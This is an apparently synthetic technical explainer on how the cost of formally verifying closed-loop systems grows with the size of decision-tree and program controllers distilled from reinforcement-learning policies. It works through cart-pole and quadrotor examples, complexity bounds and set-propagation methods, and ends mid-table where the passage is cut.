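# How the cost of closed-loop verification grows with the size of tree and program controllers

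## What is being verified: a controller in a loop with its system

A controller is a rule that maps the state of a system to an action, such as pushing a cart left or tilting a drone forward. Reinforcement learning produces a controller, called a *policy*, by trial and error, with a reward for good behaviour. The policy is usually a neural network. A network can control a difficult system well and still crash it from some rare starting position, and proving that it never does is hard when thousands of weights interact. People who need the proof therefore often train a simpler controller to imitate the network, which is called distillation. They then run a verifier on the simpler controller, which is a program that tries to prove that the system stays safe. The simpler controller is either a decision tree, which tests the state at each inner node and gives an action at each leaf, or a short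 piece of code.

### A controller with three leaves

In cart-pole, a standard test problem, the controller pushes a cart left or right along a track to keep a pole hinged on top of it upright. Four numbers describe the state: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle θ and its angular velocity ω. In the usual version, which appears in *MoËT* (2019), a run ends when the pole leans more than 12°, when the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 200 successful steps.

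Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, trained a network on this problem, distilled it into a tree and pruned the redundant nodes by hand. Two tests and three leaves remained:

```
if θ ≤ −0.014:         push left
else if ω ≤ −0.201:    push left
else:                  push right
```

The cart moves left if the pole leans or swings left, and right otherwise. A leaf's region is the set of states that the tree sends to it. Each test here compares one variable with a constant, so each region is a box, unbounded in some directions. The tree does not test the cart's position or velocity. The same controller can be written as a one-line program with an "or"; larger program controllers add arithmetic, loops and stored values.

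The argument for distilling a network into a tree before verifying it goes back to *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018). Networks are easier to train than trees but harder to reason about. The paper's algorithm, VIPER, runs the current tree, records what the network would have done in the states the tree reached, adds those pairs to the training data and fits a new tree. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action has serious consequences. The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes. If the system's dynamics are piecewise linear, safety can be written as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", which standard solvers accept. Trees can now also be trained directly with reinforcement learning, and *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) verified such trees alongside VIPER trees.

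Schilling (2023), in the talk *Verification of AI-controlled systems*, contrasted networks, which have infinitely many possible actions that vary continuously, with trees, which have finitely many and jump between them. These jumps create a difficulty specific to trees, since two nearly identical states on either side of θ = −0.014 get opposite pushes. Each decision is trivial to analyse, and most of the work lies in handling the jumps between decisions.

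### Closing the loop

A tree on its own is neither safe nor unsafe. Safety belongs to the *closed loop*, the controller and the system it steers taken together, in which each action changes the state that the controller reads next. In discrete time the loop is a recurrence,

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t)),$$

where $\pi$ is the controller and $f$ gives the next state for a state and an action.

In the usual model, the physical system moves continuously and the controller acts at regular intervals. The system follows a differential equation $\dot{x} = f(x, u)$. At times 0, τ, 2τ and so on, the controller reads the state $x$ and returns an action $u$, which stays fixed until the next reading. The interval τ is the *control period*. For the cart-pole tree above, τ is 0.02 time units, so a run of 2 time units contains 100 decisions.

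The system keeps moving between the controller's readings. Schilling and colleagues give the example of a quadrotor that has to stay inside a corridor. A discrete-time check would pass a path that leaves the corridor after one sample and returns before the next. Their method computes two sets for each control period. The first contains every state the system can pass through during the period, and the verifier compares it with the unsafe states. The second contains only the states possible at the end of the period, and it becomes the tree's next input.

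Discrete-time proofs are still valid. Some benchmarks, such as mountain-car (an underpowered car that must rock its way out of a valley), are defined as recurrences and have no states between time steps. But if the recurrence models a physical machine, the proof covers only the sampled instants, and the behavior between them needs a separate argument.

### The questions people ask of the loop

The simplest question is whether the system stays in a safe set. Given a set $S_0$ of allowed starts and a number of steps T, the *horizon*, the claim is

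$$\forall s_0 \in S_0 \;\; \forall t \le T: \; s_t \in S_{safe}.$$

A second kind of claim is that every run reaches a goal within T steps, which replaces "for all t" with "for some t". The *reach-avoid* property combines both kinds of claim. It requires every run from an allowed start to reach the goal set within T steps without entering an error state on the way.

One can also ask for safety at all times, with no horizon. No algorithm can decide this for every tree-controlled system; Schilling and colleagues proved the problem undecidable even when the action alone determines how the state moves. Safety at all times can still be proved for a particular system if some step produces only states that earlier steps already covered, because no new states can appear after that. The bounded proof then holds for all time, as it did for the cart-pole tree.

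The horizon and the safe set deserve a careful look, because the phrase "verified cart-pole controller" covers quite different theorems.

| Work | Model of the system | What must stay in bounds | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues (2018) | linear approximation, discrete time | pole angle | 10 |
| Schilling and colleagues (2023) | nonlinear, continuous time | pole angle, within 0.06 | 25, then all time |
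| König and colleagues (2026) | nonlinear, discrete time | pole angle and cart position | mean of at least 92.7 out of 200 |

For the pole, the all-time result is the strongest. (The 0.06 must be in radians, about 3.4°, since the equations of motion only make sense in radians; the paper prints a degree sign at one point.) But the repetition that extends the proof to all time is only in the pole's angle and angular velocity. That is enough for the paper's claim, because the tree ignores the cart. It does not show that the cart stays within 2.4 units of the centre, as the usual task requires, so it does not establish that the controller succeeds at that task forever.

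Verification over a short horizon can also miss failures. König and colleagues tried to verify six cart-pole tree policies with near-maximal scores for 200 steps each. All six passed at 10 steps, but none was proved safe at 200, and verification of one got as far as step 27. They then sampled 100 million starting states for one of the trees and found 12 that led to a real failure. At that rate, a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure, which is a reason to seek proofs.

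### One decision or the whole run

Much of the verification literature covers only the controller. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification and give the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. The verifier takes all sensor readings within some noise bound of that situation and checks that the policy never picks "forward" for any of them. The environment is not part of the problem. The multi-step version checks whether any run of the robot, from any allowed start, ends in a collision.

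Robustness at each step and safety over time do not imply each other. Marzari and colleagues point out that a controller can be robust at every step and still violate safety over a long horizon, because small errors compound. Conversely, a controller that works by switching between actions fails the robustness check near its switching points, even if it is safe. For example, the cart-pole tree balances the pole forever, but it fails the check at the upright position, θ = 0, with an allowed error of 0.02 in the angle, because its action changes at θ = −0.014.

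Step-wise checks have the practical advantage of needing no model of the system. Bastani and colleagues had no equations for the Atari game Pong, so they checked only robustness. Their proof that a tree never loses covers only a toy version of the game, whose equations they wrote down. A loop proof always needs dynamics that are known or safely bounded.

### Four ways an analysis can end

To answer a question about the loop, a verifier has to consider the *reachable set*, all states that the loop can be in after a given number of steps. With nonlinear dynamics, this set soon becomes too complex to compute exactly. Set-based verifiers therefore replace it at each step with a larger, simpler set, such as a box, that is guaranteed to contain it. This is called *over-approximation*, and a method is *sound* if the larger set never leaves out a reachable state. If the larger set contains no unsafe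 states, neither does the reachable set.

In the cart-pole proof, the start box allows angles from −0.05 to 0.05, so it straddles the test at −0.014, which is called a boundary crossing. The verifier cuts the box in two, applies the left push to one piece and the right push to the other, and encloses each result in a new set. The equations of motion show that after one period of 0.02, both new sets straddle a test again, and the second decision can cut them into five pieces. The worst-case growth in the number of pieces depends on the number of leaves and the horizon.

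The best outcome is a proof that no run from the allowed starts can fail within the horizon. A sound method proves this if it reaches the horizon without touching an unsafe state. The proof covers only that controller, model of the system, set of starts and horizon, and it may not hold for the real system where the model is inaccurate. For example, the 2018 cart-pole proof is about a linear approximation, which is close to the real dynamics only while the pole stays nearly upright.

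The analysis may instead return a real counterexample, a concrete starting state from which the loop fails. Solvers for logical formulas produce these because they search for values that satisfy the negation of the safety claim. Bastani and colleagues found one for their toy Pong tree, a ball that the paddle misses, and fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer. A counterexample is easy to check by running the system from that state. This is worth doing if the formula used simplified dynamics, since the simplification may have caused the failure.

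A third outcome is an alarm that may be false. The over-approximated set touches the unsafe region, but perhaps only with states that no run can reach. König and colleagues measured the slack that their cart-pole boxes add in a single step and found a median of at most 0.02% of the width of the exact result. But if the slack pushes a box slightly past a test's threshold, the box gains an extra piece with a different action, and later steps may carry that piece to states the real system never reaches. False alarms still need not be common. When König and colleagues cut the start set of continuous-action mountain-car into 16,384 slices, 98.6% of the slices without a proof contained a concrete run that missed the goal. The usual remedies are to search for a failing run by simulation, or to cut the start set more finely and try again.

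Finally, the analysis may reach its time or memory limit without a verdict, leaving it unknown whether the controller is safe. This happened in 40 of the 48 cart-pole runs in which König and colleagues alternated verification with further training. Their verifier works forward one step at a time, so everything up to the last completed step remains proved, and the 92.7 steps in the table are a lower bound. A solver that stops partway through one formula for the whole horizon usually provides no comparable partial result.

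### Which controller the proof covers

Whether a proof about a distilled tree also holds for the original network depends on how well the two agree. This agreement is usually called *fidelity*, and there are several measures of how closely the distilled controller reproduces the original's actions or its performance.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, distilled the policies of a team of five simulated drones into trees. Fidelity, the share of 20,000 held-out states in which tree and network chose the same action, was 97.9%. This is too low for their worst-case bound to transfer a safety result from tree to network. Under that bound, the network's probability of failure is at most the tree's plus the horizon times the rate of disagreement. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the added term is 4.2,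 which is useless as a bound on a probability. The term is the expected number of disagreements per episode, and the bound assumes that any of them can cause a failure. To keep the network's collision risk below their 1% threshold, starting from the tree's 0.3%, agreement would have to exceed 99.996%.

So they used simulation instead. Over 10,000 episodes, the network's safety figures came within 0.6 percentage points of the tree's, while the chance of capturing all targets differed by 4.4 points. This is decent evidence, but it comes from sampling, which the proof was supposed to improve on. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the tree, though they claim no strict bound even for the trees, and their model of the neighbouring drones also rests on estimated statistics.

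The exception is a tree that copies the network exactly. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, convert a network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through) and a discrete choice of action into a tree that picks the same action as the network in every state. They verify the tree and run the network. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network for mountain-car and up to twice as fast for cart-pole. The drawbacks are that the tree's tests compare weighted sums of all the state variables with a constant, so the leaf regions are no longer boxes, and that the tree must be as large as the network requires.

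## Measuring a controller's size and estimating the worst case

Papers usually report a tree's size as a number of nodes or a depth. A verifier's work depends more directly on the leaves, because each leaf is a separate case with its own region and its own action. The number of leaves follows from the number of nodes. A tree starts as a single leaf, and each new test turns one leaf into an inner node with two leaves below it. That adds two nodes and one leaf, so a binary tree with $N$ nodes has

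$$L = \frac{N+1}{2}$$

leaves.

A tree of depth $d$, meaning that its longest path has $d$ tests, has at most $2^d$ leaves. It reaches that limit only if every path is equally long, which is rare in trees learned from data. The tree that Schilling and colleagues trained to fly a quadrotor has depth 10 and 177 nodes, so it has 89 leaves, compared with the 1,024 that its depth allows.

### Leaves that share an action

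If two leaves under the same test give the same action, the test is redundant and can be removed. König and colleagues prune their trees this way before verification, and they note that pruning leaves every action unchanged. A proof about the pruned tree therefore also covers the original.

Leaves with the same action in different parts of the tree are harder to merge. In the three-leaf cart-pole tree, two leaves push left. Their regions touch along θ = −0.014, but together they form an L-shape in the plane of angle and angular velocity, which no single box covers exactly. The tree therefore needs three boxes even though it has only two distinct actions.

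Counting the actions is still useful. Suppose every state in a reachable set has ω below −0.201, and the angles run from −0.03 to 0. The set has states on both sides of the test on θ, but they all get the left push. Schilling and colleagues' verifier does not split such a set, which also avoids the approximation error that splitting would add.

The quadrotor tree has 89 leaves and only 8 actions, so there should be many chances to do this. A tree with continuous actions offers few, because each leaf can hold a different number. Bastani and colleagues distilled a controller for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, into a regression tree of 9,757 nodes, 4,879 of which are leaves.

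Before attempting a proof, it also helps to count the state variables and the leaves that runs actually visit. König and colleagues name the number of state variables, along with the structure of the tree and the number of steps, as a main factor in how much computation their verifier needs. Simulation can estimate the number of visited leaves, but only the verifier can confirm that a leaf is unreachable. Schilling and colleagues warn that tree size is not necessarily a good measure of difficulty, because leaves can share actions or go unused. In their experience, the number of boundary crossings matters most.

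### One decision: cost grows with the number of leaves

The easiest question is a step-wise one: how far can a sensor reading drift from a given state $s_0$ before the tree's action changes? Bastani and colleagues answered it leaf by leaf. For each leaf $\ell$ whose action differs from the action at $s_0$, they solved a small linear program, which finds the nearest state in that leaf:

$$\min \varepsilon \quad \text{such that } s \text{ passes every test on the path to } \ell \text{ and } |s_i - (s_0)_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } i.$$

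The smallest of these distances is the margin at $s_0$. Computing it for a tree with $L$ leaves takes at most $L-1$ such programs, each with one constraint per test on the path plus two per state variable.

The linear programs are unnecessary when every test compares one variable with a constant. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, compute the box of each leaf in one pass down the tree, then the distance from the state to each box. The cart-pole tree pushes right at the upright state, θ = 0, ω = 0. The two leaves that push left are 0.014 away in angle and 0.201 away in angular velocity, so the margin is 0.014. The computation takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

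Bastani and colleagues measured how the running time of their version of the check grows with tree size on the Atari game Pong. Their VIPER tree had 769 nodes, and the check took just under 2.9 seconds per state. DAGGER, the older imitation algorithm that VIPER extends, needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same perfect score, and the check on that tree took 36 to 40 seconds. With about 10 times as many nodes, the check took 12 to 14 times as long. This is slightly faster than linear growth, probably because the bigger tree has longer paths.

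They ran the same check on a neural network with Reluplex, a solver for networks with ReLU units. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the five test states and had no answer for the fifth after an hour. It also located the margin only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree. The comparison covers only five states and uses a solver published in 2017, and the network was trained separately from the one the tree imitates. Tools for verifying networks have had years to improve since, and Marzari and colleagues describe step-wise checks as the most mature class of verification tools for learned policies. The size of the gap may therefore be out of date, but the near-linear growth for trees follows from the method.

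### Several trees at once

If one tree is too crude, a designer may combine the outputs of several. Random forests average them, and gradient boosting machines sum them. Each state then falls into one leaf of every tree, so $B$ trees with $L$ leaves each allow up to $L^B$ combinations of leaves. Five trees with 16 leaves each allow up to 1,048,576 combinations, compared with 80 cases for a single tree with the same total number of leaves.

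Many combinations are impossible. If one tree's leaf requires x ≤ 0 and another's requires x > 5, no input reaches both. Chen and colleagues use a convenient fact about boxes: if every pair in a collection of boxes overlaps, then all of them share a common point. A verifier can therefore find the possible combinations from pairwise overlaps. For $K$ trees with up to $n$ leaves each and $d$ input variables, Chen and colleagues give the cost of an exact check as

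$$\min\{O(n^K),\; O((2Kn)^d)\}.$$

The second expression comes from counting cells in the input space. The trees have at most $Kn$ leaves in total, so each variable has at most $2Kn$ box edges, and these edges cut the space into roughly $(2Kn)^d$ cells. If $d$ is small and fixed, the cost is polynomial in the number of trees. In general the problem is NP-complete, meaning that a claimed counterexample is easy to check but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one quickly in every case.

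In *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) measured this effect of dimension. Their tool, VoTE, goes through the trees one at a time, keeps the box of inputs that satisfy all the tests so far, and drops a branch as soon as the box is empty. They tried to enumerate every combination for trees of depth 10 on two problems. On the first, predicting a collision between two vehicles from six inputs, the number of combinations grew exponentially with the number of trees, but the growth slowed with each added tree and the number stayed far below the limit of $2^{dB}$ (here $d$ is the depth). On the second, recognising handwritten digits from 784 pixels, they could enumerate the combinations for up to four trees, but aborted the run with five trees after 72 hours. Trees trained on 784 pixels seldom test the same pixel, so few combinations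 contain contradictory tests.

The collision data also show that maximum depth can be a poor measure of size. A forest of 25 trees with a maximum depth of 20 took 2,520 seconds to check for robustness. A second forest with the same two settings, trained on data with added noise, took 53,387 seconds, almost 15 hours. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani inspected the trees and found that the first forest had many branches shorter than the maximum depth, and so fewer combinations.

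Search order also mattered, but less. Their earlier tool, presented in *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications*, always followed the left branch first and took 5,499 seconds on the forest trained without noise. VoTE follows the branch with the smaller box first, so it tends to find contradictions sooner.

Narrower questions can avoid the explosion. For the digits, VoTE could check robustness when the noise was confined to a 5 × 5 pixel window, and the largest forest took 1,552 seconds for the whole test set. To check that the outputs stay within a range, VoTE first adds up the smallest and the largest leaf value of each tree, which takes time proportional to the total number of leaves. All the random forests passed this test in a fraction of a second. The bounds were too loose for the gradient boosting machines, and the exact method could not finish on the ones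 for the digits.

Later work has greatly extended the practical limits for ensembles. Chen and colleagues' approximate method merges the trees in groups and gives a guaranteed lower bound on the margin. On an ensemble of 200 trees, it took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about 10 minutes for a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). According to *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020), each merging step is exponentially harder than the one before, so the method stalls after a few steps and rarely gives the exact answer. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) instead proposes training ensembles of a restricted form, called large-spread, which can be verified in nearly linear time.

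According to *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), a combination of MILP and SMT solving has handled ensembles of 800 trees for one kind of sensitivity question. SMT solvers decide whether a logical formula over numbers can be made true. However, *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) lists exponential growth in the number of boxes as the main obstacle to scaling its method.

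### The same tree, many times over

A closed loop multiplies cases in the same way with a single tree. The start set can overlap all $L$ leaf regions, which gives $L$ pieces after one step. Each piece moves under its own action and can overlap all $L$ regions again. After $T$ steps there can be $L^T$ pieces, one for each possible history of leaves. Schilling and colleagues give this as the worst case for their verifier. For the quadrotor tree, two steps allow 7,921 pieces, three allow 704,969, and the full 30 steps allow

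$$89^{30} \approx 3 \times 10^{58}.$$

The depth-based figure of 1,024 leaves would have given $2 \times 10^{90}$.

These are sequences of leaves. There are fewer distinct action sequences, at most $A^T$ for $A$ distinct actions, which is $8^{30}$ or about $10^{27}$ for the quadrotor. Two pieces with the same action sequence have moved under the same equations, so a verifier can in principle treat them together, although their union may have an awkward shape.

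The worst-case bound depends far more on the horizon than on the leaf count. The quadrotor tree has 89 leaves and runs for 30 steps. Removing one leaf lowers its bound by 29%, whereas removing one step divides it by 89. An ensemble controller has a larger bound than a single tree, since $B$ trees of $L$ leaves each allow up to $L^{BT}$ histories over $T$ steps.

Repeating a tree over time differs from adding trees together. All the trees in an ensemble read the same input, so a verifier can detect a contradiction by intersecting boxes. In a loop, the state changes between decisions, so the verifier has to propagate a set of states through the dynamics to rule out a history. The result is usually an over-approximation, which may not rule out every impossible history.

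The bound is far above the cost of real runs. The table gives the bound for the five trees that Schilling and colleagues verified. In Acrobot, a two-link pendulum has to swing its free end up to a given height.

| Tree | Nodes | Leaves | Most leaves its depth allows | Actions | Steps $T$ | $L^T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 25 | 8 × 10¹¹ |
| Mountain-car | 9 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 200 | 6 × 10¹³⁹ |
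| Acrobot, first tree | 7 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 500 | 10³⁰¹ |
| Acrobot, second tree | 9 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 500 | 3 × 10³⁴⁹ |
| Quadrotor | 177 | 89 | 1,024 | 8 | 30 | 3 × 10⁵⁸ |

Each of the five analyses took at most 6.5 minutes. The true number of pieces can range from one, if no reachable set ever straddles a test, to $L^T$, if every set straddles every test at every step. In these runs it must have stayed very close to the lower end.

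### How a tree can run a Turing machine

No algorithm can avoid the worst case altogether, because Schilling and colleagues proved that the reach-avoid problem is undecidable without a time limit. With a time limit, the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. Its complete problems are the hardest in the class and are generally believed to need exponential time. Both results hold even for *state-independent* systems, in which the next state, in discrete time, is the current state plus the action, with start, goal and error sets described by linear inequalities.

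The bounded problem is in PSPACE because finding a failure takes little memory. A procedure can guess a bad starting state and simulate the run, storing only the current state and a step counter. Computing the complete reachable set takes much more memory, because the verifier has to store every piece of the set.

The hardness proof uses a tree that imitates a Turing machine whose head never leaves the cells that hold its input. The state of the controlled system has one variable for each tape cell, one for the machine's internal state and one for the head's position. The tree tests the internal state, then the head's position, then the symbol under the head, which together identify one row of the machine's instruction table. The action in the leaf it reaches then adds the right amounts to the variables to change the symbol, update the internal state and move the head by one cell.

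Their example has three internal states, three cells and four symbols. The tree has 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 leaves. The variables start at (2, 1, 3, 0, 1), which encodes a tape with a left marker, the symbol 1 and a right marker, the internal state 0 and the head on cell 1. The tree selects the leaf with action (0, −1, 0, 2, 1), and the next state is (2, 0, 3, 2, 2). The machine has replaced the 1 with a 0, moved the head to the right and entered its accepting state, which is the goal. (The paper gives the number of nodes as proportional to the sum of the three counts. That sum describes the depth. The number of leaves is their product, which is still polynomial, so the proof holds.)

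Without a time limit, no algorithm can decide for every loop with a tree controller whether the loop reaches its goal, even with only three state variables. Schilling and colleagues show this by encoding a two-counter machine, a simple computer that can add one to a counter, subtract one, jump if a counter is zero, and stop. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it stops. Two of the variables hold the counters, and the third holds the current line of the program. Each line becomes a subtree of one or two leaves, and the loop reaches its goal exactly when the machine stops.

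### Reading the bounds for a given controller

Both constructions start from a single state, so a reachable set never falls on both sides of a test, and a set-based verifier would carry one point from step to step. The difficulty comes entirely from the length of the run. With an input of 20 symbols, the same kind of machine needs a tree of only 264 leaves, but the step limit in the proof is about $10^{15}$. The theorem allows this because the horizon is measured by the number of digits needed to write it down. The PSPACE result therefore has little bearing on proofs over 30 or 200 steps.

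Short horizons are still hard in the worst case because a loop can compute the output of a tree ensemble. Let the state hold the ensemble's input, a running total and a step counter. At step $k$ the controller tests the counter, goes down the $k$-th tree, adds that leaf's value to the total and leaves the input alone. After $K$ steps the total is the ensemble's output, so deciding whether the loop can push the total past a threshold within $K$ steps is the NP-complete problem for ensembles. The controller is a single tree only as large as the $K$ trees together, and the start set is an ordinary box. Unless P = NP, a tool that always returns a correct yes or no must therefore be slow on some trees even over modest horizons. Practical tools sometimes return no verdict, and a time-out alone does not show that a tool is badly written.

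The theorems do not show that any particular controller is hard to verify. Their trees encode computations in exact integers, and the states lie exactly on the thresholds. The test $x \le 0$ must detect when a variable equals 0, so any upward error sends the run to the wrong leaf. There is no reason to expect a tree distilled from a balancing or steering policy to behave like this, and it may be easy to verify, as the quadrotor tree was.

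The worst-case count $L^T$ holds for any dynamics, so when it is small enough for a computer to handle, the number of pieces cannot be what stops the proof. With a limit of a million pieces, this guarantee extends to 12 steps for a tree with 3 leaves, 4 steps for one with 16 leaves and 3 steps for one with 89. (In a program controller, paths through the code take the place of leaves.) Beyond that range, $L^T$ doesn't predict the actual number of pieces, and the quickest way to estimate it is to run the verifier for the first few steps and measure how fast the number grows.

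## Propagating sets of states through a tree

The bound $L^T$ counts every possible history of leaves. A set-based verifier creates a new piece only when a test in the tree splits one of its current sets, so it usually handles far fewer than $L^T$ pieces. The number depends on the dynamics, the size of the start set and the shapes the verifier uses to represent its sets.

### One step of the algorithm

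The verifier keeps a list of sets that together contain every state the loop can be in at the current step. At the beginning the list holds only the start set. Each step then has four parts:

1. Push each set down the tree. At every inner node, compare the set's range in the tested variable with the threshold. If the whole range lies on one side, the set follows that branch and the verifier ignores the other one. If the range straddles the threshold, cut the set in two and send each part down its own branch.
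2. Move each piece under the action of the leaf it reached, and enclose the result in a new set.
3. Drop every set that duplicates another one or lies inside it.
4. Compare the remaining sets with the unsafe states. Stop if any of them touches an unsafe state, and otherwise go on to the next step until the horizon.

In the cart-pole example, the test on the angle splits the start box in two. The part with the larger angles goes on to the test ω ≤ −0.201. Its angular velocities are all −0.05 or more, so this test doesn't split it, and the whole part reaches the "push right" leaf. The first decision therefore produces two pieces, although the tree has three leaves.

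Part 1 takes little computation when each test compares one variable with a constant, because only the smallest and largest values of that variable in the set matter. Schilling and colleagues also use this for sets with curved edges. Such a set lies on one side of a threshold exactly when the smallest box around it does, so their tool can use the box to check whether a cut is necessary.

Their tool also keeps a set whole if all the leaves it reaches share an action. In his talk, Schilling gave an example where this does not help. His tree tests the signs of two variables and returns −1 if the signs agree and 1 if they differ, so it splits a set around the origin into four boxes for only two actions. The two boxes for each action touch only at a corner, so no simple shape can replace them, and the verifier has to follow all four.

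Part 3 loses nothing, because every state in the dropped set is also in the larger one, so checking the larger set will find any failure that starts in the dropped set. König and colleagues drop a set only if the other set arrived under the same action. They do not give a reason, but their verifier uses each set's recorded recent actions to trace a violation backwards, and the condition keeps the latest action correct.

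A verifier can choose the order in which it processes the sets. König and colleagues advance the whole list one step at a time, which lets them compare all the sets of a step with each other. A verifier could instead follow one piece to the horizon, then go back for the next. It would then never hold more than about $L \cdot T$ sets, but it would miss duplicates unless it separately stored the other sets of each step. Advancing the whole list therefore saves time when duplicates are common. When they are rare, following one piece at a time saves memory.

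### What the steps cost

Let $N_t$ be the number of sets on the list at step $t$, and let $k_t$ be the average number of pieces into which the tree cuts each of them. With $c_{tree}$ for the cost of one descent and $c_{dyn}$ for the cost of moving one piece, the total is roughly

$$C \approx \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} N_t \,(c_{tree} + k_t\, c_{dyn}), \qquad N_{t+1} \le k_t N_t.$$

Part 3 adds up to $N^2$ comparisons for $N$ new sets if the verifier compares every pair.

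If no test ever cuts a set, then $N_t$ and $k_t$ are 1 and the total computation is $T(c_{tree} + c_{dyn})$, which is linear in the horizon. The number of leaves has little effect, because an uncut set goes through at most as many tests as the tree's depth. In the quadrotor tree, that is 10 tests, compared with 88 for a set that overlaps all 89 leaf regions. At the other extreme, $k_t = L$ at every step and the number of sets reaches $L^T$.

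Real runs lie in between, and small differences in how often tests cut sets greatly change the number of sets. Suppose the tree cuts a fixed share $p$ of the sets in two at each step and the verifier never drops one. After $T$ steps there are $(1+p)^T$ sets. Over 200 steps, a share of 1% gives 7 sets, 5% gives about 17,000, and 10% gives 190 million. Doubling the tree's depth at most doubles the computation needed to pass a set down the tree uncut. Larger trees need more computation mainly because a deeper tree usually has more thresholds in the region where the loop operates.

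### A system whose sets repeat

Two systems, each with one state variable, show how far the amount of computation can fall below the bound and what happens if the verifier skips part 3. Both controllers have one test and two leaves, so the bound is $2^T$ for each.

In one system, the controller pushes the state towards zero in steps of 0.3:

$$x' = x + 0.3u, \qquad u = +1 \text{ if } x \le 0, \text{ and } -1 \text{ otherwise.}$$

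The start set is [−0.2, 0.1].

| Step | Sets on the list | Does the test cut a set? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−0.2, 0.1] | yes, at 0 |
| 1 | [0.1, 0.3] and (−0.3, −0.2] | no |
| 2 | [−0.2, 0] and (0, 0.1] | no |
| 3 | [0.1, 0.3] and (−0.3, −0.2] | no |

(A round bracket means the endpoint is not in the set.) At step 0, the states up to 0 move right by 0.3 and the others move left by 0.3. Each resulting set lies entirely on one side of zero, so it moves as a whole at step 1. The two sets at step 2 together make up the start set, so the pattern repeats.

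This repetition is a *fixpoint*, a step that adds no states beyond those already covered. Every state the loop can reach lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so the loop is safe for all time if all states in that range are safe. The proof takes two steps and needs at most two sets. For a horizon of 100 steps, the bound $2^T$ would be about $10^{30}$.

Rounding can make such a proof fail. If the verifier rounds every bound outwards to stay sound, the sets at step 2 come out slightly larger than the start set, and the containment check fails by a tiny margin. Checking a slightly larger start set fixes this. From [−0.35, 0.35], one step leads only to states between −0.3 and 0.3, which leaves a margin of 0.05 for rounding at each end. The larger set contains the original start set, so the proof covers the original too.

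### A system that doubles its sets

The other controller acts on a system that stretches distances:

$$x' = 2x - u, \qquad u = +1 \text{ if } x > 0, \text{ and } -1 \text{ otherwise,}$$

with start set [−1, 1]. The test cuts the set at zero. The left half [−1, 0] moves to $2x + 1$, which covers [−1, 1]. The right half (0, 1] moves to $2x - 1$, which covers (−1, 1]. Each half has become a copy of the whole start set (apart from one endpoint), so the test cuts both again at the next step. Without part 3, the list holds 2, 4, 8 and then 16 sets, and after 30 steps more than a billion. At two 8-byte numbers per interval, they fill 17 gigabytes with copies of the same interval.

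If the verifier drops duplicates and contained sets, one set remains after the first step. That set lies inside the start set, so the proof for all time is complete. Under König and colleagues' rule, two sets remain, one for each action, and the number never rises above two. Without the check, the same analysis would run out of memory.

Every sequence of left and right halves has a starting state that produces it, so the number of histories equals the bound $2^T$. The verifier avoids this growth because it stores only the current set of states, without the histories that led to them. Any method that has to distinguish histories cannot avoid the growth this way.

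Small errors also double at each step in this system, so a set that extends to $1 + \delta$ instead of 1 extends to $1 + 2\delta$ one step later. An initial excess of $6 \times 10^{-8}$, the size of a rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic, grows to 1 after 24 steps. The example avoids this only because its endpoints are −1, 0 and 1, and a computer can double these numbers and subtract 1 without rounding. With an endpoint that needs rounding, or an approximation in the dynamics, the verifier would soon report states that the loop never reaches.

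### Fixpoints when the sets are only enclosures

With over-approximated sets, a fixpoint needs a more careful argument. It is not enough to show that the true reachable set at some step lies inside the union of the earlier enclosures. Those enclosures also contain states that no run had reached in the earlier steps, and the new set may include some of them, so a proof must also cover what happens after those states. Schilling and colleagues' algorithm does this because it propagates each enclosure as a whole, and so follows every state in it, reachable or not.

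The check itself can take a lot of computation, because their sets are Taylor models, which have curved edges, and it is hard to decide whether one lies inside a union of others. Right after a cut, however, the pieces are boxes, which are easy to compare, so the tool looks for a fixpoint only then. This was enough for the cart-pole proof, which started from two boxes. Schilling and colleagues added the second, which allows angular velocities from −0.2 to 0.2 instead of −0.05 to 0.05, to make the problem harder. In simulation, some runs came close to the angle limit of 0.06, so the enclosures had to be tight.

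The same reasoning works for controllers that are not trees. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) describes a pipeline that uses reachable sets over a short horizon to find an invariant, a set that the loop never leaves once inside. The pipeline searches for the invariant in fast floating-point arithmetic and then certifies the result in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, so an error in the search cannot produce a false proof.

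Schilling and colleagues' fixpoint check does not apply to systems whose equations change with time, because the same state may behave differently later. It also finds no fixpoint if some variable keeps drifting, as a cart's position may do while the pole stays upright. The cart-pole proof avoids this by comparing only the pole's angle and angular velocity.

### Boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models

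A verifier has to choose a shape for its sets, and no common shape is exact for both the tests and the dynamics.

| Set type | After a test on one variable | After a dynamics step |
|---|---|---|
| Box | exact | box around the result |
| Zonotope | zonotope around the piece | exact if the dynamics are linear |
| Taylor model | box, in Schilling and colleagues' tool | polynomial plus an error interval |
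| Hybrid zonotope | exact | exact if the dynamics are linear |

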